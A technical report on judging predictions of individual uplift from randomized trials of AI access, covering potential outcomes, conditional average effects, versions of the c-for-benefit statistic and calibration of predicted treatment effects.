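# Testing predictions of who gains from AI access in randomized trials: c-for-benefit, calibration of treatment effects and average uplift

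## Average uplift, individual uplift and why the second cannot be observed directly

A randomized trial of AI access measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI and give both groups the same tasks. The comparison group often has ordinary internet search. The difference between the two groups' mean scores is the average uplift. Governments and AI developers use such trials to judge whether a model would help someone do harm, such as carry out a biological attack, and other researchers use them to study productivity in fields such as software or law. Many of the trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and the 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants.

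Average uplift doesn't show who gained or by how much. Analysts can try to predict each participant's uplift with a model that uses baseline characteristics, which are those measured before assignment, such as skill, education or prior AI use. These predictions are hard to check because, unlike a rain forecast, they can't be compared with an observed outcome, since nobody can observe how much one participant gained from the AI.

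### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define causal effects using potential outcomes. Each participant has two, the score they would get with the AI and the score they would get without it, and their true gain is the difference. In a parallel-group trial, each participant works in only one condition, so researchers see only one of the two scores.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland gives the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. A test in June gives the child's score under that program, but no test can give the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard one. Sometimes an assumption gets around the problem. Someone who flicks a light switch off and on is confident of its effect because the room presumably stays the same in between. That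 assumption is harder to justify for people, who learn, get tired and remember the task. Within-person trials, in which each participant does some tasks with the AI and some without, rely on a version of this assumption.

Holland's statistical solution gives up on the individual. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

mean(score with AI − score without AI) = mean(score with AI) − mean(score without AI)

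Each mean on the right can come from different people, so a trial with two separate groups is enough to estimate the left side.

Nothing similar works for the share of people who gained or the median gain, because both depend on which AI score belongs to the same person as which non-AI score. A randomized trial does not reveal that pairing, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives bounds on the share of people harmed. Suppose 50% of people pass without the AI and 65% pass with it. Under these bounds, the AI may have harmed anywhere from nobody to 35% of people, and helped 15% to 50% correspondingly. Even an infinitely large trial would not narrow that range, but baseline characteristics can. If half the people are novices, whose pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, and half are experienced, whose pass rate stays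 at 80%, the AI can have harmed at most 20% of people overall. With numerical scores, the average effect can be positive even when most people lose, as *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) notes.

### What a model can estimate

The conditional average treatment effect is the average uplift among people who share the same baseline characteristics. It is more specific than the overall average uplift, but it is still not one person's true gain. A model can estimate both averages from a randomized trial, but estimating one person's true gain requires further assumptions that usually cannot be tested.

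Papers often call the conditional average an "individualized" effect. Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021) use the word themselves in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, but they warn that the quantity describes groups of people with the same characteristics. Predicted individual uplift is therefore a group average applied to one member of the group.

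Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, gives an artificial example of how far average and individual uplift can diverge. Each person's gain is 1 + X + Z, where X is a characteristic the researchers measured and Z is an unmeasured one with three times the spread. Both average zero. If their correlation is −1/3, Z offsets X on average, and the mean gain is exactly 1 at every value of X. The best possible model would therefore predict a gain of 1 for everyone, yet the formula implies that about 36% of people lose. The model can't identify them because the data don't include the information that separates winners from losers.

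A participant also has no single correct predicted uplift, because the prediction depends on which characteristics the model includes. In another of Vegetabile's examples, two analysts of the same trial condition on different characteristics. One finds that uplift rises toward the extremes of the characteristic they chose, the other finds that it falls toward the extremes of theirs, and both are right. Each characteristic is an effect modifier, meaning a baseline characteristic with which the size of the uplift changes.

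### Two meanings of "uplift"

In AI evaluation, "uplift" usually means how much better people do on average with the AI than without it, but usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for these trials, notes that the UK AI Safety Institute has tied the word to help for bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between model versions. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, and AI access sometimes makes people worse at a task. In this report, uplift can be zero or negative.

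Marketing statisticians already used "uplift" in a different sense. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modelling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2017) describes uplift modelling as a set of techniques for estimating the incremental impact of an action on a customer outcome, typically so that a company can choose whom to target. A retailer gains little by sending a coupon to someone who would have bought anyway, so it needs to predict for each customer whether the coupon would change their behavior.

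The marketing sense of "uplift" seems related to the AI sense, although the two are described as unrelated in the guidelines. An analyst who applies uplift modelling to an AI trial estimates the average effect of AI access for participants with given characteristics. If those estimates are correct, their mean over all participants is the average uplift.

### Two trials with the same average

In each of two hypothetical trials scored out of 100, half the participants are novices and half have experience with the task. In the "even" trial, everybody gains 15 points from the AI. In the "split" trial, each novice gains 30 points and the experienced participants gain nothing.

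| | Mean without AI (both trials) | Mean with AI, even trial | Mean with AI, split trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Experienced | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Everyone | 52.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Both trials have an average uplift of 15 points, but they support different decisions. Suppose an employer has licenses for half its staff. Under the even trial's results, the total gain is the same whoever gets them. Under the split trial's results, each license adds 30 points if it goes to a novice and nothing if it goes to an experienced worker. If a license is worth its price only when it adds more than 20 points, the even trial supports buying none, while the split trial supports buying them for novices.

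It is less clear who should be trained. In the even trial, there is no reason to single anyone out. In the split trial, the experienced half are the candidates, since they had the AI and gained nothing from it. Training would help them only if they had used the AI badly, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did or whether it had nothing to add to what they already knew. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed with it after six months of learning.

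The difference is clearer in a risk assessment. Suppose the task represents a step in making a weapon, and a score of 70 indicates dangerous competence. In the even trial, the AI raises the typical experienced person to 70 but leaves the typical novice below it. In the split trial, novices reach 70 and experienced people do not. An assessor would worry about a small group of skilled people in the even trial and a much larger group of unskilled people in the split trial. Paskov and colleagues similarly note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior rather than on average effects.

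An analyst may not be able to tell from the scores alone which situation holds. If scores scatter around each group's mean in the same way throughout, the AI arm looks identical in both trials, with half the scores centered on 60 and half on 75. The trials differ in who scored around 75, and an analyst can see that only if the researchers recorded experience before assignment.

The spread of scores can sometimes indicate that gains differ between people. Post and van den Heuvel (2022), in *On the distribution of individual causal effects of binary exposures*, show that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the outcomes in both arms of a trial must have the same variance, so unequal variances rule out a uniform effect. Suppose a random half of participants gained 30 points with the AI and the rest gained nothing, regardless of how well they would have scored without it. If the standard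 deviation is 20 points without the AI, it would be 25 with it. From those two figures, an analyst could conclude that gains differed, with a standard deviation of at least 5 points. To get the true figure of 15, the analyst would have to assume that a person's gain is unrelated to their score without the AI, which trial data cannot confirm. Equal spread is consistent with both uniform and varying gains, as the even and split trials show.

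Other methods bound the number of people who benefited. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, reanalyzed a trial of teacher training with 164 trained teachers. Their combined test suggested that roughly half of those teachers benefited, whereas a single, badly chosen test could have suggested that only a small minority did. Such results are useful for judging a program as a whole, but deciding which teachers to train next still requires predictions from baseline characteristics.

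### What randomization guarantees

Any such prediction depends on the trial's assumptions, and random assignment ensures two of them. The two arms are alike at the start, apart from chance (exchangeability), and everyone has some probability of landing in either arm (positivity). Hoogland and colleagues list two more that random assignment does not ensure. "With AI" has to mean one well-defined thing (consistency), and one participant's assignment must not affect another's outcome (no interference).

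Both assumptions are harder to meet in AI trials. A provider can update a model mid-study without telling anyone; one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw the same model begin to refuse far more requests. If the change reaches all participants alike, the comparison between arms remains valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. Interference occurs through spillover, for example when an employee with the AI shares its templates with colleagues who don't have it.

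Another problem is contamination, which occurs when members of the control group use AI themselves. This is easy for an internet-only control group, whereasControl participants in a drug trial would have trouble getting the drug. The comparison then still estimates the effect of offering people access, but it understates the effect of using the AI compared with using no AI.

Contamination does more damage to predictions of uplift when it is uneven across groups. Suppose everyone gains 15 points from using the AI, but a third of the experienced controls secretly use it and no novice controls do. The measured uplift is then 10 points for experienced people and 15 for novices, so a model will wrongly identify experience as an effect modifier.

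Randomization also makes the groups comparable only at baseline, because people don't drop out at random afterwards. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* give the example of struggling control participants who quit, leaving a more skilled control group. They state that this inflates the apparent effect of the AI, but this seems to be a mistake, since a more skilled control group would shrink the apparent effect.

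### How to judge a prediction of uplift

Discrimination for benefit is good if the people with larger predicted gains are, on the whole, the people who gain more. Calibration for benefit is good if the predicted gains are the right size, so that people with a predicted gain of 10 points gain about 10 on average. A model can have either property without the other. In the split trial, predictions of 16 points for novices and 14 for experienced participants put everyone in the right order, but the sizes are badly wrong. A prediction of 15 for everyone matches the average gain exactly but gives no information about who gains more.

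Neither property can be observed directly. Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) stress in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* that analysts cannot compare a predicted effect with an observed one, because each person has only one observed outcome. Analysts therefore need a stand-in for the observed effect. C-for-benefit, for example, uses the difference in outcomes between two similar participants, one with the treatment and one without. Such stand-ins are noisy, especially for pass-or-fail outcomes. A model may predict a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of passing, but the difference between two people's results can only be −1, 0 or 1.

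Differences in uplift between groups are also harder to estimate precisely than the average uplift, especially in small trials. Suppose a trial has 110 participants, split equally between the arms and between novices and experienced people, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The standard error is about 4 points for the average uplift and about 8 points for the difference in uplift between novices and experienced people. A model with a dozen baseline characteristics must estimate many such differences, and some will look large by chance.

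If analysts then test the model on the participants they used to build it, those accidents raise its score, which is called its apparent performance. Optimism is the amount by which that score exceeds the one the model would get on new people from the same population. Analysts can estimate optimism by resampling the original participants many times, rebuilding and retesting the model each time. External validation avoids the problem by testing the finished model on people whose data were not used to build it.

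## How c-for-benefit works and what it measures

C-for-benefit adapts the concordance statistic, or c-statistic, which medical researchers use to check predictions of risk. To test predictions of stroke, for example, they pair every patient who had a stroke with every patient who didn't. The c-statistic is the share of these pairs in which the model predicted a higher risk for the patient who had the stroke. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

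A model can predict outcomes well and still be poor at predicting who gains from a treatment. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) show this in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, using 1,000 simulated patients and two deliberately flawed models. The first model, which left out an effect modifier, explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, and the second explained 26%. But the first explained only 32% of the variation in the true benefits, which the researchers knew from the simulation, while the second explained 95%.

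Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues proposed c-for-benefit in *The proposed ‘concordance-statistic for benefit’ provided a useful metric* (2018). In data from a trial that compared stents with heart surgery, two models had almost the same c-statistic, 0.725 and 0.719. C-for-benefit was 0.590 for the first, which lets the treatment's effect depend on patients' characteristics, and 0.552 for the second, which does not.

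The second model can still rank patients a little, because a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor changes their probabilities by different amounts. If AI access doubled everyone's odds of passing a test, a person's chance of passing would rise from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%, depending on where they started. Hoogland and colleagues point out that differences in predicted uplift for pass-or-fail outcomes therefore reflect both how likely people were to succeed without the treatment and how they respond to it.

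### From predictions to a score

Applied to an AI trial in which participants pass or fail a task, the original procedure has four steps.

1. Predict each participant's uplift from their baseline characteristics. This is the predicted chance of passing with the AI minus the predicted chance of passing without it.
2. Match each participant who had the AI with a control participant whose predicted uplift is as close as possible.
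3. In each matched pair, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and subtract the control participant's result from the AI participant's. The observed difference is +1, 0 or −1. The pair's predicted uplift is the average of its two members' predictions.
4. Compare every pair with every other pair and drop the comparisons in which the observed differences are equal. C-for-benefit is the share of the remaining comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed difference also had the larger predicted uplift.

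Four pairs are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Predicted uplift | AI participant | Control participant | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | pass | fail | +1 |
| B | 0.20 | pass | pass | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | pass | fail | +1 |
| D | 0.00 | fail | pass | −1 |

Four pairs make six comparisons. A and C have the same observed difference, so that comparison is excluded. The model correctly orders A and B, A and D, B and D, and C and D. It gets B and C wrong because B had the larger prediction but C had the larger observed difference. The c-for-benefit is therefore 4 out of 5, or 0.80.

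If the model had predicted 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 instead, the score would still be 0.80, since only the order matters. Errors in the size of the predicted benefits also barely change the score in more realistic cases. In *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023) simulated a diabetes prevention trial and then distorted the model that had generated the data. Tripling the coefficients that make the treatment effect vary between patients lowered c-for-benefit only from 0.639 to 0.628.

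When two pairs have the same predicted uplift, the comparison usually counts as half right, so a model that predicts the same uplift for everyone scores exactly 0.5. That model is correct in the "even" trial described earlier, where everybody gains 15 points. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model is useless or that there are no differences in uplift to rank.

### Why a perfect model scores far below 1

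Suppose everyone has a 0.4 chance of passing without the AI. With it, half the people have a 0.7 chance and the other half stay at 0.4. The true uplift is 0.3 for the first half and zero for the second, and a perfect model predicts these values. Suppose also that the matching is perfect, so both members of each pair come from the same half.

A pair from the first half has a difference of +1 when the AI participant passes and the control participant fails, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other entries follow in the same way.

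| Pair drawn from | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gain 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| People who gain nothing | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Half of all comparisons are between a pair of gainers and a pair of non-gainers. In these, the gainers have the larger difference with probability 0.42 × 0.76 + 0.46 × 0.24 = 0.430 and the smaller one with probability 0.24 × 0.58 + 0.52 × 0.12 = 0.202. If the two differences are equal, the comparison is excluded.

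The other half of the comparisons are between two pairs of the same kind. Their observed differences are unequal with probability 0.598 for gainers and 0.614 for non-gainers, or 0.606 on average. The two pairs have the same predicted benefit, so each of these comparisons counts as half right.

c-for-benefit = (½ × 0.430 + ½ × ½ × 0.606) ÷ (½ × 0.632 + ½ × 0.606) ≈ 0.59

No better model exists in this population, because the predictions are already the true effects. Ties account for part of the shortfall, since the score would be 0.68 without them. The rest comes from chance in individual results. Hoogland and colleagues imagine observing the same patient both with and without a treatment that cuts the patient's risk from 25% to 20%. If the two results were independent, the patient would do better with the treatment 20% of the time, worse 15% of the time, and the same 65% of the time.

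In the simulation by Maas and colleagues, a perfect model scored 0.639. Benefit varied widely among the patients, from slight harm in the group with the lowest predictions to a 36-point reduction in risk in the group with the highest.

Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, calculated the score of the true effects in 20 hypothetical populations and found values from 0.537 to 0.977. The two highest, 0.952 and 0.977, came from populations in which the treatment almost always helped some people and almost always harmed the others. Populations with only small benefits and small harms had low scores, and Bouvier and colleagues note that trial data commonly look like that. A score of 0.58 would therefore be close to the best possible in some trials and well below it in others, so analysts can't compare scores from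 two trials without knowing how much uplift varied in each.

### What the difference within a pair contains

The calculation above assumed that the two members of each pair were alike in every way that matters. In practice they aren't, and Hoogland and colleagues work out what happens then. The expected difference in a pair is:

(AI participant's uplift) + (AI participant's chance of passing without the AI − control participant's chance of passing without the AI)

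The second term has nothing to do with the AI. It is zero if the two people would have done equally well without it.

Suppose the AI's uplift is 0.2 for everyone, but skilled people go from 0.6 to 0.8 while unskilled people go from 0.3 to 0.5. Matching on predicted uplift can pair a skilled person with an unskilled one, because their uplift is the same. If the skilled person has the AI and the unskilled person is the control, the expected difference between their outcomes is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the roles are reversed, it is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and neither difference is close to the actual uplift of 0.2.

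Because assignment is random, skilled people with a given predicted uplift are equally likely to land in either arm, so errors from differences in skill average out to roughly zero over many pairs. They still add noise to every comparison, which pulls c-for-benefit toward 0.5.

Matching people exactly on their baseline characteristics would remove the problem. Analysts can often do this with one or two characteristics, but a dozen yes-or-no characteristics have 4,096 possible combinations, and a typical AI trial has only about 55 people in each arm, so exact matches are harder to find. If analysts accept inexact matches, they have to decide how much a difference in education should count against a difference in prior AI use. Efthimiou and colleagues consider the assumption that matched people share the same baseline risk "very strong".

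### Four versions of the measure

Researchers have handled the matching problem in different ways, and the resulting versions of c-for-benefit err in different directions. The last column of the table below shows the direction of error that Hoogland and colleagues derived or found in simulations when they tested models on new data.

| Version | Matching | Prediction checked | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
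| Original | On predicted uplift | Average of the two members' predicted uplift | Slightly too low |
| Pairwise | On baseline characteristics | Predicted difference between these two particular people | Too high |
| Control-matched | On predicted chance of passing without the AI | AI participant's predicted uplift | Almost none on average, but more scatter |
| Model-based | None | Each person's predicted uplift | Almost none if the outcome model is right |

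Matching on predicted uplift makes models harder to compare, because each model produces its own pairs and so its own set of observed differences. Maas and colleagues therefore match on baseline characteristics, which gives every model the same pairs. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the characteristics by their spread and allows for correlations between them.

They also change the prediction from the average of two predicted uplifts to the AI participant's predicted chance of passing with the AI minus the control participant's predicted chance without it. Van Klaveren, Maas and Kent (2023) argue for the same definition in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a response that shares its main title with the article by Efthimiou and colleagues. The definition is appealing because the prediction then refers to the same quantity as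 the observed difference, including any mismatch between the paired participants.

Predicting the mismatch then raises the model's score. In the example with a uniform uplift of 0.2, a model that can distinguish skilled from unskilled people would predict 0.5 for one kind of mismatched pair and −0.1 for the other, and the observed differences would also tend to be higher for the first kind. If half the pairs were of each kind, the score would be about 0.68, even though everyone gains equally. Those matches are unrealistically bad, but milder mismatches have the same effect on a smaller scale. In a small artificial table from Maas and colleagues, the members of one pair have predicted benefits of 0.065 and 0.067, but the pair's predicted effect is 0.146. They acknowledge that predictions vary more for pairs than for individuals, especially in small samples.

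In the control-matched version, Hoogland and colleagues instead match people on their predicted chance of passing without the AI, then subtract each person's prediction from their result before taking the difference. If the predictions are accurate, what remains is the AI participant's uplift plus random noise. This corrects the bias but requires a good model of how people do without the AI, preferably one built on separate data. In their simulations, the extra variability outweighed the reduction in bias.

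Their other proposal, the model-based version, drops the matching. It compares every person with every other person and uses a model to calculate the chance that the first gained more than the second. For a pass-or-fail outcome, this can happen in five ways. The AI may turn the first person's fail into a pass while the second passes either way, fails either way, or goes from a pass to a fail. Or the first person may pass either way or fail either way while the AI turns the second person's pass into a fail. The chance of each is the product of four predicted probabilities, two per person, and the five products add up to the chance that the first person gained more.

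The score is then the share of comparisons in which the first person also had the larger predicted uplift, with each comparison weighted by that chance. This calculation gives the 0.59 above when all the probabilities are correct.

The model-based version uses everyone, whereas one-to-one matching leaves some people out when the arms differ in size. (Analysts who match can repeat the calculation with random subsets of the larger arm.) The model-based version was also the most accurate in the simulations. However, it works only with models that predict outcomes both with and without the treatment. Some machine-learning methods estimate only the uplift, and for those analysts can still use the original version.

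### Outcomes with more than two values

C-for-benefit was developed for trials with binary outcomes, but many AI trials score participants on a scale. Efthimiou and colleagues note that it can easily be extended to these trials by matching people as before and using the difference between their scores. They chose not to pursue this extension because they had doubts about the measure.

Even a perfect model still has a c-for-benefit well below 1. In the earlier "split" trial, novices gain 30 points and experienced people gain nothing. Suppose scores scatter around each group's mean with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of about 28 points, and a pair of novices has a larger difference than a pair of experienced people only 77% of the time. Half the comparisons are also tied on the prediction, so a perfect model scores only 0.64.

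If the analyst recoded the same results as pass or fail with a threshold of 70, the perfect model would score 0.66. The score rises slightly even though recoding discards information, because many close comparisons become ties and drop out. So a higher c-for-benefit doesn't always mean better data or a better model.

For continuous outcomes, Hoogland and colleagues suggest a different target. They set aside chance variation in individual results and assess whether the model correctly ranks people by their average uplift given their characteristics. A perfect model then scores 1. Since the true averages are unknown, the analyst fits a second model to new data and calculates the rank correlation between the two models' predictions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Noise in the second model lowers the score. Computing it on the original data isn't meaningful, because the model would be compared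 with itself and the match would be perfect. Readers of a study that reports c-for-benefit for a continuous outcome need to know which version was used, because a perfect model can score 0.64 on the original version, while 0.64 is mediocre on this one.

Some versions of c-for-benefit handle survival times. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) defines benefit at a fixed time after treatment, and *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, an analysis of kidney disease patients, uses matched groups instead of pairs.

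### Does it have a defined target?

Efthimiou and colleagues object that the quantity that c-for-benefit is supposed to estimate "is not clearly defined". Using a different matching rule changes both the estimate and the true value that an infinitely large trial would converge on.

Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*, measured how much the choice of matching method can change the score. They took one fixed predictor that gave two of three types of patient the same prediction, and applied it to 498,501 artificial populations. Matching on patient type and matching on the prediction usually gave scores within 0.05 of each other, but the gap reached 0.25 in some populations. The predictor was arbitrary and some of the populations were extreme, so the largest gaps are probably rare in practice.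 But even a gap of 0.05 is larger than the 0.038 difference between van Klaveren and colleagues' two heart models.

Even when the matching rule is fixed, how the analyst draws pairs affects the mix of participants in them. Suppose 80% of participants are experienced and 20% are novices. If the analyst draws two people at random and keeps them only when they are of the same type, 94% of the pairs kept are experienced. If the analyst draws one person first and then looks for a match, the share stays at 80%.

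Hoogland and colleagues answer the objection by defining a target for the measure. The target is the probability that, for two random people whose true gains differ, the model predicted the larger gain for the one who gained more, with tied predictions counting half. They show that the original c-for-benefit estimates this probability if the matching on baseline characteristics is perfect. So the measure has a sensible target, and different matching rules give estimates that are off by different amounts. This seems a fair answer, but it relies on a further assumption about the two potential outcomes.

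### The correlation nobody can observe

Xia and colleagues show that a perfect model's c-for-benefit also depends on how each person's result with the AI relates to their result without it, which a parallel-group trial can't measure.

The 0.59 example assumed that, among people with the same characteristics, passing with the AI is unrelated to passing without it. If instead the AI never turns a pass into a fail, 30% of the people in the first half gain, everyone else is unaffected, and the perfect model scores 0.79. If the two results are as negatively correlated as the pass rates allow, it scores 0.57. Each arm has the same pass rates in all three cases, so no amount of trial data could distinguish them.

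For continuous outcomes with normal distributions, Xia and colleagues derive a formula for the perfect model's score, which simplifies to:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, where r = (standard deviation of predicted uplift) ÷ (standard deviation of true individual gains)

Suppose predicted uplift has a standard deviation of 10 points and the unexplained part of each result has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the unexplained parts with and without the AI are uncorrelated, the score is 0.61. If their correlation is 0.9, the score rises to 0.77. If their correlation is 1, the score is 1, because the characteristics then explain all the variation in gains.

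This variation does not affect the matched-pair calculation, which uses two different people whose results are independent once their characteristics are the same. The calculation gives 0.59 in the first example whatever the truth about individuals. According to Xia and colleagues, the developers of c-for-benefit acknowledged that they were assuming independence. The objection therefore undermines reading the score as the probability of correctly telling which of two people really gained more. It does less damage to a narrower reading, in which the score describes how well predictions order the differences between matched people. For AI access, a person's results with and without the AI are probably positively correlated rather than independent, because someone who can do a task unaided will often manage it with the AI too. The matched-pair score would then understate how well a good model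 ranks individual gains.

The model-based version also assumes that a person's outcomes with and without the AI are independent, because it multiplies their chance of passing with the AI by their chance of failing without it. Bouvier and colleagues make the same assumption in their 20 populations and say that it will often fail, for example in a trial that compares two doses of one drug.

### When the best predictor loses to guessing

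Xia and colleagues' most serious criticism is that c-for-benefit is not a proper scoring rule, which means that in some cases incorrect predictions can be expected to score better than the true ones. They give an example with two equally common types of tumor.

| | Surgery helps | No difference | Surgery harms | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade tumor | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
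| High-grade tumor | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

High-grade patients benefit more on average because surgery harms fewer of them, so the best predictor gives them the higher prediction. But low-grade patients more often have the best result, so in a comparison between one patient of each type, the low-grade patient more often has the greater benefit. The best predictor therefore scores 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. The ordinary c-statistic doesn't have this problem because its outcome has only two values. When the outcome has three values, the group with the higher average benefit can still have the lower benefit more often in these comparisons.

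The same thing can happen with perfectly matched pairs in an AI trial. Suppose AI access raises novices' pass rate from 0% to 50% and experienced people's from 20% to 69%. Novices gain slightly more, 50 points against 49. But a pair of experienced people has a difference of +1 about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair of novices. The correct predictions score 0.49, and a model that reversed the order would score 0.51.

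Xia and colleagues searched a grid of possible probabilities for two equally large groups and found 283,523 combinations, at most about 2% of the valid ones, in which the best predictor scored below 0.5. The median score among them was 0.492. The lowest score they report is 0.419, but this looks like a rounding error. Both groups in that case have an average benefit of 0.94, so the best predictor doesn't distinguish between them and should score 0.5.

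When Xia and colleagues kept only the cases compatible with independent potential outcomes, which is what matched pairs reflect, the lowest score was 0.483. Under that assumption, the flaw still lowers the score in the two-group cases they searched, but by less than 0.02, which is small compared with the sampling error in any trial of ordinary size. The flaw matters more as a reason not to choose between two models based on a small difference in c-for-benefit.

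Xia and colleagues recommend the concentration of benefit as an alternative. *Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) explains it through a choice between two people when only one can have the treatment. The index is the proportion of the expected benefit lost by choosing at random rather than by the larger prediction. In the example where half the people gain 0.3, a random choice gains 0.15 on average. Choosing by the true uplift gains 0.225 on average, because at least one of the two would gain three times out of four. The index is therefore 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.225, or one third. Calculating the index requires no matching, and the result does not depend on the unobservable correlation.

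The index's weakness is that it divides by an average. If half the people gain one percentage point and half lose one, choosing people at random produces no average gain, so the index reaches its maximum of 1 even though the effects are small. In the calculations by Bouvier and colleagues, the index was 1 in eight of the 20 populations, including some in which nearly everyone's effect was close to zero. C-for-benefit was low in several of those, which is arguably the more useful result.

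### What the model-based version assumes in return

The model-based version avoids the noise and arbitrary choices of matching, but it relies on a model of outcome probabilities in both arms. If an analyst takes those probabilities from the same model that made the predictions, the score shows what the model would score if it were correct, so it isn't evidence that the predictions are right.

Suppose a model exaggerates the differences in the 0.59 example and predicts gains of 0.4 and −0.1 instead of 0.3 and zero. Its average and order are still right, so its real score is still 0.59, but the score calculated from its own probabilities is 0.65. To test the model, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities using data from people who weren't in the sample used to build it. Those estimates are unreliable if the new sample is small or if the second model, used to estimate the probabilities,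 has the wrong form.

The c-for-benefit calculated from a model's own predicted probabilities is still useful as a reference value. Hoogland and colleagues suggest calculating it for the people in a new sample, to show how high a correct model could score given how much those people differ. If this value is 0.65 but the observed outcomes give 0.59, one possible reason is that the model's predictions are too spread out. The observed c-for-benefit alone would not reveal this, because the predictions would still be in the correct order.

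## Calibration of predicted uplift and what it adds to a ranking

C-for-benefit barely changes when predicted uplifts are the wrong size, so a model with a good score can still predict gains that are far too large or too spread out. Calibration checks compare the size of the predicted gains with the trial's results.

### Comparing the averages

The simplest check compares the mean predicted uplift with the difference between the two arms' mean scores. If the model predicts an average gain of 15 points and the observed difference is 9, the predictions are 6 points too high on average. Efthimiou and colleagues call this gap the mean bias.

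Average uplift can't test anything else about the predictions. In the "even" trial described earlier, everyone gains 15 points, but a model that predicts 30 for novices and zero for experienced people would pass this check, as would one that predicts the reverse. Efthimiou and colleagues compared two flawed models on simulated patients and found identical mean bias, although one model captured far more of the variation in true benefit.

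### Comparing the arms within groups

A more demanding check is to sort participants by predicted uplift, divide them into groups, and compare the two arms within each group. Because assignment was random, the difference in mean outcome between the arms estimates the group's average uplift.

The result will be too favorable if a participant's own outcome influenced their predicted uplift. Efthimiou and colleagues use cross-validation to prevent this. They divide participants into, say, ten groups and predict the uplift in each group with a model built on the other nine.

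Suppose an analyst cuts the participants of a pass-or-fail trial into three equal groups.

| Group | Predicted uplift in pass rate | Observed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Middle third | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Highest third | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Everyone | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The mean is right and so is the order. But predicted uplift rises by 0.30 from the lowest group to the highest, while observed uplift rises by only 0.12. The calibration slope is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4, and the line through the three points is:

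observed uplift = 0.09 + 0.4 × predicted uplift

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between people, as overfitted models usually do. The analyst can use the line to correct the predictions to 0.09, 0.15 and 0.21 without changing the ranking.

A model can have a slope near 1 and still capture little of the variation in uplift. Efthimiou and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.97 and 0.94 for their two models, even though one was far better than the other at predicting who benefited. A model that includes only one of two effect modifiers can still predict the average gain correctly at each value of that modifier.

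Small trials can't estimate the slope well. With 110 participants and pass rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.17 for each group's uplift and about 0.8 for the slope. An observed slope of 0.4 would be compatible with both a true slope of 1 (a perfect model) and a true slope of 0 (a useless one). The trial would need roughly 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that a true slope of 0.4 differs from 1.

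### Calibration with outcome models

Hoogland and colleagues object that grouping requires arbitrary cut points and often leaves few people in each group. They fit a line to all participants instead, using separate predictions of how each person would do with and without the AI.

For numerical scores, the analyst first calculates a proxy for each participant's uplift. If the participant had the AI, the proxy is their actual score minus their predicted score without it. If they were in the control group, it is their predicted score with the AI minus their actual score. The analyst then regresses these proxies on the uplift that the model predicted.

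For pass-or-fail outcomes, the equation is:

logit P(Y = 1) = [β₀ + β₁δ(x)](2A − 1) + g₀(x)A + g₁(x)(1 − A)

- Y is 1 if the participant passes and 0 if they fail, and P(Y = 1) is the chance of passing.
- The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).
- x stands for the participant's baseline characteristics, and A is 1 for people with the AI and 0 for controls.
- δ(x) is the uplift predicted by the model under test, in log-odds.
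- g₀(x) and g₁(x) are the log-odds of passing without and with the AI.
- β₀ is the calibration intercept and β₁ the calibration slope.

For someone with the AI, the right side reduces to their log-odds without it plus a corrected version of the predicted uplift, and for a control participant, to their log-odds with the AI minus the same corrected uplift. Suppose the model predicts that AI access raises a person's chance of passing from 0.40 to 0.70, an uplift of 1.25 in log-odds. If β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 0.4, the corrected uplift is 0.50, and the person's chance with the AI is only 0.52.

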